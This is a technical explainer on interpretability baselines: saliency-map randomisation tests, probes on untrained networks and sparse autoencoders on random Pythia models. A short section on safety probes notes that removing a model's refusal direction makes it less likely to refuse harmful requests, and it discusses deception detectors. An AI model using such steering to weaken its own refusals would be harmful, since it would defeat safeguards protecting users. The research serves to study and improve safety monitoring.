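Training changes which patches of the image appear in the saliency map. The first filters of a trained classifier respond mainly to edges, so smooth areas disappear and the map looks like a line drawing. The map from a random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of the image, while the map from the trained one kept only some patches.

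Even the ordinary gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby neurons are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the gradient even if the filter is random.

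Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the output score, called relevance, among the neurons below, layer by layer. One common rule uses only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The rule always passes 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and it passes on the second neuron's relevance as 40% and 60%. After five layers, the first neuron has 57.2% of the relevance if it all started at the first neuron, and 57.0% if it all started at the second. The label being explained determines the starting point, so it has almost no effect on the final map.

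Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally behave like this. They then tested the methods on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, starting the backward calculation from random values. For almost all the methods with modified backward rules, different starting values gave results with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 at the input. For an image of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles Spaniel". DeepLIFT avoided the problem because it mixes positive and negative contributions in the backward calculation.

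Newer methods can have this weakness too. *Hidden Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper, randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Maps from two other methods from the paper, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed more than those from any of the established methods in the comparison.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) use one theorem to show that Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only LRP rule both approximately reproduce the input in a wide random network with one hidden layer, if the weights favour no direction. They suggest reading the maps as a picture of the information that reaches the decision, rather than as a score for each pixel. On this reading, the maps help show which details a network filters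 out, but not why it chose one label over another.

### When the maps ought to match

A failed test counts against a method only if the trained and random networks should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the usual tasks don't guarantee this. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a good map of the trained network highlights the digit. If a random network also responds mainly to the digit, a good map of it looks much the same. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre, which may cause the same problem.

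They therefore designed tasks where the correct maps should differ. In the first, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, some images had a rectangle or circle added to the digit, and separate networks learned to name either the digit or the shape. In the third, each image contained two small photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label.

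Guided Backpropagation passed on all three tasks. It highlighted both photographs in the pair when the network was random, but only the espresso after training. The ordinary gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation.

This refutes the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, but not the narrower claim about the network's later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, and training on the new tasks could have changed the early filters enough to remove the irrelevant object from the maps. Their comparisons also rely mostly on looking at example maps. The cat and dog image is stronger evidence because the label changes but the network doesn't. Nie and colleagues ran a similar check on 10,000 ImageNet images and found that Guided Backpropagation maps for two randomly chosen labels differed much less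 than gradient maps did.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise another objection about cascading randomization. When only the top layers are random, the trained layers below still activate strongly in some places and weakly in others. If the trained layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a good map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization.

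Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a random neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. This bound rises to 25% if the weak group has a hundred times as many inputs as the strong one.

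Randomising one layer hardly changes what some networks compute. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer in a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels were still clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed either, which was the right result because the network was still computing much the same thing.

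These arguments excuse some similarity after partial randomisation. They don't excuse the X-ray example, where every layer was random and no trained activations remained.

Binder and colleagues also point out that another kind of test ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order. They covered the highest-scoring parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On three architectures, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants found influential regions better than the gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients did.

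This test isn't decisive because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, covered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Zheng and colleagues argue that a map resembling the image would do well on it anyway. The advantage also disappeared when Hooker and colleagues retrained the network after removing the highest-scoring pixels. In that 2018 experiment, which Sixt and colleagues discuss, both Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random.

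### How to compare two maps

The result can depend on how the similarity between maps is measured. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are equally bright and the rest are black, as in a simple drawing of a digit. Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random slopes gives two maps. Their absolute values have a rank correlation of about 0.98 because the black pixels are zero in both maps, but their signed values have a correlation of about zero. Integrated Gradients can therefore seem to fail when absolute values are compared and pass when signed values are compared.

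In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by x − b (the input minus a baseline) from Integrated Gradients. As they randomised an Inception network, the maps without this factor soon looked like noise, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was roughly half as high as with the factor. Much of the apparent insensitivity to randomisation therefore came from multiplying by the image. They recommend checking maps both with and without the factor.

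Dropping the factor isn't always an improvement, because the values then no longer add up to the change in the score. Whether the sign matters depends on how the map is used. Someone who looks only at which pixels are bright in an absolute-value map will see the digit in either case, so the failure does affect them.

A measure can also be too generous. SSIM includes a factor of

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

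where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no map can be expected to score lower than one with zero covariance. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores.

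Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, and part of the gradient's good performance on the randomisation test may come from that rather than from its dependence on the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank saliency methods.

### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise in gradient maps. It also randomises from the bottom layer upward, so that no trained layers feed into random ones.

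Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains just a small part of the original differences on these networks.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in each map into bins and calculates their entropy, H, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly across the bins. The score is

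(H_random − H_trained)/H_trained,

so a method does well if its map becomes more complex when all the weights are random. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Maps of pure noise ranked lower than under the original test, though not always last.

It is unclear, though, whether a good method should produce a rise in entropy. Guided Backpropagation highlights selected patches of an image when the network is trained and all the image's details when the network is random. Its map could therefore become more complex just because it copies more of the image.

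Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, at least one of the new versions was more reliable than the original. Many of the gains were small, and the highest score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The maps from every method they examined changed to some extent with random weights, so all the methods passed the weaker yes-or-no test.

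### Transformers and text

Recent work on vision transformers shows that the choice of measure is still a problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer with a built-in explanation map, tested on medical images. After complete randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure because it had barely changed. But only 10.9% of the top tenth of its patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance, so by that measure the map had changed almost completely.

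The cosine is high because the maps have only positive values, which vary little around their average. If the values in two unrelated maps of this kind vary by about 20% around the same average, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. Integrated Gradients, whose values can be negative, had a cosine of 0.628 in the same test.

Other transformer maps also depend on the weights. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomising the attention layers of DeiT-small from the top down destroyed the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports large changes in the maps for its own architecture. But their similarity to the original maps soon levelled off as more layers were randomised, and it was higher by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

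A map may also hide changes in the calculation behind it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward calculation as a distribution of paths through the network and compares these distributions directly. As more layers were randomised, the paths differed clearly from the trained network's, even where the maps still looked alike. Comparing paths doesn't help someone who sees only the map, but the result suggests that some of the information missing from the map is lost when the paths are added up for each pixel.

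A map that depends on the learned weights may still highlight the wrong part of an image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 image models, including two vision transformers, on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them match the regions that people had marked as relevant. A mismatch may come from the network rather than the map, since a network can reach the right answer by using the background.

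There is less evidence on language models. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised BERT after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The Integrated Gradients scores changed quickly even when multiplied by the input, and their typical cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero. This is partly because a language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. The method adds up the scores across the list, so positive and negative values cancel, and the list, unlike an image, has no visible outline to show through. A method that fails the test on images may therefore pass it on text because of how people display its results. None of the more recent studies discussed here repeats the test on a model that generates text.

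## What does a probe find in an untrained network?

A probe can find a lot of information in layers with random weights, including parts of speech and, to some extent, the locations of cities. Random layers pass on much of their input, and the probe is trained to use it. Probes usually do better on trained layers, but the improvement over random layers is much smaller than the improvement over guessing.

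### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled examples and record the activations at one layer, without changing the network's weights. If h is the list of activations for a word, a linear probe computes

Ah + b,

which gives one score for each possible label. Training adjusts only A and b so that the correct labels get the highest scores. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. If the target is a number, such as a latitude, the probe is a linear regression, and its score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that it explains.

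Some researchers use a small MLP as the probe, because the network may store a property in a way that no linear function can read. But Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy could therefore be due to what the network computes or to what the probe learns.

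### Why random layers preserve information

Multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between inputs. If the matrix has k rows of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled to keep the average squared distance the same, the squared distance between two inputs typically changes by a fraction √(2/k), which is about 5% for k = 768. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves every distance within a set of points if k is large enough compared with the logarithm of the number of points. ReLU layers make inputs more alike, as described earlier, but a linear probe can subtract the part that all inputs share.

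This is enough for any task where the label depends only on which words are present. Suppose a film review is positive exactly when it contains the word "wonderful". Suppose also that each word has a random vector with 768 entries and length 1, and that a ten-word review is represented by the sum of its words' vectors. The dot product of two different words' vectors is typically 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. The dot product of the review with the vector for "wonderful" is about 1 if the word is present and about 0 if it isn't, with a typical error of 0.11. A threshold of ½ is more than four standard deviations from both values, so it almost never gives the wrong answer. The probe only has to learn the direction of the vector for "wonderful", and that vector doesn't need to contain any information about what the word means.

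Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, tested this kind of task on sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. One of their ten tasks was to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. A probe given only the average of the sentence's word embeddings (the learned vectors that represent each word) was 91.6% accurate. Another task was to recognise sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped, as in "This new was information". A probe given the average was 50.8% accurate on this task, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because averaging discards word order.

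Conneau and colleagues also found that accuracy on the 1,000-word task correlated strongly with performance on practical tasks such as classifying sentences, and they asked whether those tasks were the right ones for judging encoders. Wieting and Kiela's *No Training Required* (2019) showed that such tasks could reveal little about an encoder. Modern trained encoders improved surprisingly little on random encoders that used trained word embeddings.

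Much of the probes' accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, starting from either pretrained or random word embeddings. With one architecture, probes for three linguistic properties were 78.3%, 74.0% and 68.5% accurate with pretrained embeddings, and 62.9%, 69.5% and 62.8% accurate with random ones. A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings therefore tests only what the later layers add, while a fully random one also removes what the embeddings have learned.

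### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can do by itself. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a part-of-speech tag at random and used it wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

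The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with 1,000 hidden neurons was 97.3% accurate on the real tags, but it was also 92.8% accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

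Researchers can check a probing result with a control task, which changes only the labels to test the probe, or with a random network, which changes only the weights to test the representation. Hewitt and Liang used both checks on a version of ELMo with trained word embeddings and an untrained recurrent layer. A linear probe on the untrained layer was 96.3% accurate on parts of speech, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

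But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one. Random tags were easier to learn from the untrained layer, which suggests the probe could identify individual words more easily there. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer must rely more on properties that emerged in training. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe was 79.9% accurate on the untrained layer, 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 84.5% on its second.

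High selectivity doesn't show that training put a property into a representation. Even the untrained layer had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, much higher than the 4.5 that the large MLP probe got on a trained layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, which goes too far if the claim is about learning. Selectivity is still useful for comparing layers with the same probe.

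Researchers have also criticised the design of the control task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best model for the control task just memorises each word's tag, so the task is a poor match for a real linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its new probe, which works by prompting the language model, was 74.5% accurate on random tags and so had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

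Researchers still use control tasks, but can adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct an answer the model gives without it. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on the layers the paper focuses on did better than this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat it by 0.28 on average, and those on Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.26.

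### How hard is the property to learn?

A probe may reach the same accuracy on two networks but need far more data or more weights on one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In their simpler method, the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block contains 0.1% of the data, and each of its labels takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on this block and use them to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. After each block, they retrain the probes on all the labels sent so far. A property that the probe can learn from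 a few examples has a short code, because the probe predicts most of the later labels well.

Measuring how many bits it takes to send the tags corrects a misleading result for ELMo's word embeddings. An MLP probe was 96.3% accurate on random tags and only 93.7% on real parts of speech, which gives a negative selectivity. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The probe could eventually memorise the random tags, but it needed many more examples.

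Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random matrices. Each cell in this table gives the probe's accuracy and the length of the online code in kilobits. The last two columns are for the first layer above the embeddings.

| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
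| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

The random layer helps because it mixes in information about neighbouring words. "Love" is usually a verb after "to" and a noun after "the", and a probe can learn this from a random mixture of "love" and the word before it. For parts of speech, the random layer saves 168 kilobits compared with the embeddings alone, which is 62% of the 270 that the trained layer saves. It saves only 12% as much as the trained layer for types of phrase, and 9% as much for semantic roles. When measured by accuracy instead, the random layer's improvement on semantic roles is almost a third of the trained layer's.

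Description length isn't always shorter for the trained network, though. On the last task, Voita and Titov's other method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave a slightly shorter code for the random second layer (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8). The online code was shorter for the trained layer.

### The Dead Salmons experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained transformers with many copies that have random weights, which shows how much probe accuracy varies across random networks. The first two experiments use BERT, an early Google language model, and 100 such copies.

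In the first, a linear probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, using activations averaged over the words. The probe did far better than chance on every layer of trained BERT. But it did not do significantly better on any of those layers than on the random copies, although the gap tended to widen in the later layers.

The experiment is only weak evidence that trained BERT represents sentiment no better than a random network. It used 1,000 sentences, with 900 for training each time, and each BERT layer has 768 activations. With that many activations, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 900 examples perfectly unless something limits its weights, so the probes may have been too noisy to detect a real difference. The task also suits random networks, because individual words like "wonderful" are strong clues to sentiment.

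In the second experiment, the probe had to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, the only layers that remained significantly better than the random copies. Their advantage over the random copies was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the words.

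The third experiment revisits a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time, the 100 random copies kept the trained word embeddings, and only the transformer blocks above them were random.

A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, around 100 standard deviations better than guessing. In the random copies, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model generally did slightly better than the random copies, and by its final layers it was about 25 standard deviations ahead. Its advantage over the random copies is therefore not due to chance, but it is much smaller than its advantage over guessing.

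A difference of 25 standard deviations isn't necessarily large in practice, because the random copies varied so little that even a small improvement in R² stands out. The random blocks also make the map worse than it is in the embeddings. A trained model could score higher than them just by preserving the information in the embeddings, so showing that its later layers build a better map also requires a comparison with the embeddings. Training produced the embeddings, so an R² of 0.45 is itself evidence of something learned about geography, though not in the transformer blocks.

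### Do safety probes need an untrained baseline?

Safety researchers train probes to recognise falsehoods, refusals, toxic text and deception. To conclude that a model has learned to represent truth, they need to show that a probe does worse on an untrained copy of the model. If they only want a detector, they mainly need to know how many bad cases the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises on realistic new data. A probe on a random network that did well on both measures would also be a useful detector.

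*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even practical tests can give spurious results without a comparison case and an estimate of uncertainty. Testing a detector on new data and checking it against shuffled labels deals with much of this problem. An untrained baseline is still useful because it may show where the detector will fail. If a deception probe does as well on a random network as on the trained one, it is probably responding to the wording. It may then miss a lie told in ordinary words, and a text classifier could do the same job without the model's activations.

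Researchers can also choose test cases where individual words don't reveal whether a statement is true. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" are false. A linear probe on the sum of the word vectors effectively gives each word a fixed score. The true pair and the false pair contain the same words, so their total scores are equal, and no threshold can separate the true statements from the false ones. A nonlinear random network might separate these four statements, since it can respond to combinations of words, but that wouldn't help with a city the probe had never seen. With trained embeddings, the probe might still succeed on a new city, because the embeddings contain information about where places are.

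Two recent papers on safety-related probes use other checks. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for concepts including toxicity and truthfulness on Google's Gemma-2-2B. It traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's next word, then switched off the features that were in only one group. Switching off the features specific to the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Switching off the features specific to the next word changed that word every time but lowered the probe's score only to 101.8.

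Some of this separation comes from the study's design, because Palit and colleagues chose features that seemed to affect either the probe's score or the model's next word, but not both. The result still shows that a probe can read something that has little effect on what the model writes next. For truthfulness the separation was less clean, and switching off the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases. These interventions show what a probe's score depends on in a trained model, but a probe's score on an untrained model would also depend on some of that model's features.

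### Carrying probes between trained models

The other paper, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), tests whether a probe or direction from one trained model works in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 110 pairs of a source and a target model. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's.

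They carried three tools through the map. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. The correctness direction scores possible answers to a question, and the sentiment probe classifies film reviews. For the first two tools, they measured

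recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of target's own tool − effect of no tool).

Suppose a model normally refuses none of a set of harmless requests, but refuses 80% of them when researchers add its own refusal direction and 40% when they add the carried direction. Recovery is then 50%, since 40% is half of 80%.

The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. With 5,400 ordinary questions, average recovery was 54% for adding the refusal direction, 77% for correctness on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and only 16% for correctness on ARC (science questions). Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on raised these figures to 102%, 98% and 88%. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough. The sentiment probe's accuracy also rose, from 81.7% to 89.6%, about the same as the target's own probe. Random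 directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

The prompts matter so much because the map is a ridge regression, whose penalty λ keeps its weights small. If the prompts' activations have a total squared variation of S along one of their main directions, the map keeps a fraction S/(S + λ) of that direction. It therefore loses any direction along which the activations never vary. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map only on school maths problems, it recovered 2% of the refusal effect.

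Transferring the refusal direction saves no labelling, because the same 16 prompts of each kind are enough to build a direction in the target model that recovers 97%. Armstrong and colleagues instead see the transfer as evidence that both models have the same mechanism. The transferred correctness and sentiment tools are more useful in practice, since they did better than anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations.

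All the controls in these comparisons are directions carried between or added to trained models, so they show that the choice of direction matters but not that the source has to be trained. An untrained source would be a harder test because the map is fitted to the target. Armstrong and colleagues run the source on harmful and harmless prompts, convert the activations with the map, and take the difference between the two averages. If the map predicts the target's activations well, this difference will be close to the target's own refusal direction, whether or not the source has learned anything about refusal. A random source might preserve enough about the wording of the prompts for this to work. The 54% recovery is harder to explain this way because the map was fitted on ordinary questions, with no harmful requests.

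## Do sparse autoencoders tell trained networks from random ones?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often find latents in random transformers that look about as meaningful as those in trained ones, according to the scores researchers usually report. Tests for something specific, such as the positions of the pieces in a chess game, easily separate the two. SAEs are trained without labels, so researchers have to judge afterwards whether the latents mean anything.

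### How a TopK autoencoder works

Let x be a list of d activations from one layer of a network. A TopK SAE, the kind that Heap and colleagues mainly used, computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder, W_enc, gives each of n latents a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction for each latent and adds up the directions of the K remaining latents, each multiplied by its latent's score. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the offset b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

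Suppose d is 2, b is zero, K is 1, and the SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each latent's score is the dot product of its direction with x. For x = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so the SAE keeps the third latent and rebuilds x exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). For x = (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6. The SAE keeps the first latent and returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

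Sparse autoencoders use more latents than there are activations because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A single neuron would then respond to many unrelated things, but writing the activations as a sum of a few directions could separate them.

Earlier SAEs used a ReLU and a penalty on the total activation of the latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that the penalty also shrinks the activations that the SAE needs. TopK requires no penalty, and researchers can set the number of active latents directly.

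### The usual scores

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0.

Loss recovered measures how well the network still works when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. If H is the network's usual prediction error, H₀ its error when zeros replace the activations, and H* its error with the SAE's version, the score is

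(H* − H₀)/(H − H₀).

If a network's loss is 3 with its original activations, 11 with those activations removed, and 3.4 with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss, because it reverses 7.6 of the 8-point increase. This score is useless for a random network, because its predictions are very poor whichever activations it uses.

The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model's explanation of a latent predicts where the latent is active. Heap and colleagues mostly report a version called fuzzing, in which a language model sees passages with some words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the latent is active. Their score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

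A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the explanation was bad. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes measures that don't need one. But researchers still rely on explanations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, uses them to argue that a new kind of transformer has more interpretable neurons, since it scores 43% higher than an ordinary transformer with the same prediction error. That comparison changes the architecture but not the training, so showing how much of the score comes from training would require scoring an untrained copy of the new transformer too.

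### Pythia with and without training

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on residual stream activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The residual stream is the running total to which each transformer block adds its output. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as input activations (262,144 for the largest model), with 32 active at a time.

The paper compared the trained Pythia model with three random variants. The first had Pythia's initial weights, from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random Gaussian weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings of the tokens (words or word fragments) and the matching output weights.

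They also ran a control that should fail. They replaced the trained model's embeddings with fresh random noise at every position, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained model and the random variants overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference.

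In small models such as Pythia-70m, the random variants scored noticeably lower than the trained model, and the gap was smaller in larger models. A sample of 100 latents could also miss a small difference in average score, so the overlap doesn't show that the scores are equal.

The auto-interpretability score may be unreliable even for trained models. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues also tried a much smaller SAE, with only twice as many latents as activations and four latents active at a time. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but its auto-interpretability score was about the same.

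### Latents that follow a single token

The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated each latent most and calculated what share of its total activation, pᵢ, fell on each token. They then calculated the entropy of these shares,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With base-2 logarithms, this is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 for a latent that responds equally to eight tokens.

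In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers depended less on any one token. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way. One latent from layer 28 of a random Pythia-6.9b was active on the fragment "lat" in a web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the name of the Russian writer Sergei Dovlatov. Another, from a model at initialization, was active on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. By contrast, one latent in layer 8 of the trained model was active on "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development" and on the word "Authority" that followed.

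High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. The noise control had the highest entropy throughout, because its latents responded to many kinds of tokens with no describable pattern. The informative latents are those that respond to many tokens and still have a good explanation. Heap and colleagues found such latents in the trained model, but in the random ones, the explanations generally got worse as the range of tokens grew.

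This also explains why the average score fails. A latent that responds to one token is very easy to explain, so an SAE that has learned little more than a list of tokens can score well.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the data is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, mostly zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

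Wx = (WD)z.

The features in z are the same and just as sparse, but their directions have changed. An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones. A nonlinear layer could destroy this sparse structure, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the structure was still visible after a random MLP.

The second explanation is that random layers make their input sparser. To test it, Heap and colleagues generated sparse data in 256 dimensions, with about five of 512 features active at a time, and Gaussian data with the same mean and spread. SAEs could reconstruct the sparse data with far fewer active latents. Most of this difference disappeared after both datasets passed through a random MLP, because the random layer made even the structureless Gaussian data look sparse. Pretrained word vectors also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random MLP.

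They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers, but the noise control provides some evidence. Even if a layer makes noise look sparse, the latents have no consistent connection with the text, and a language model can't explain them. Amplification may therefore contribute to the good reconstruction, while good explanations of the latents seem to require tokens with consistent vectors. The control is an imperfect test of this because its blocks were trained.

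Consistent vectors may also explain why the gap narrows in larger models. Two random vectors of length 1 have a typical dot product of 0.044 if they have 512 entries, as in Pythia-70m, and 0.016 if they have 4,096, as in Pythia-6.9b. Token vectors therefore overlap less in the larger model, and an SAE can separate them more cleanly. The number of latents may also contribute, since the SAE for the smallest model has only 32,768, too few for one per token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000. But this can't fully explain the narrowing, because changing the number of latents eightfold on Pythia-160m hardly affected the scores.

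### Experiments that separated the two

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared a one-layer transformer with a copy in which they had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. A person who rated latents from both found the trained model's more interpretable. Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where auto-interpretability scores also differed between the two models, but whether they differ depends on which score one uses.

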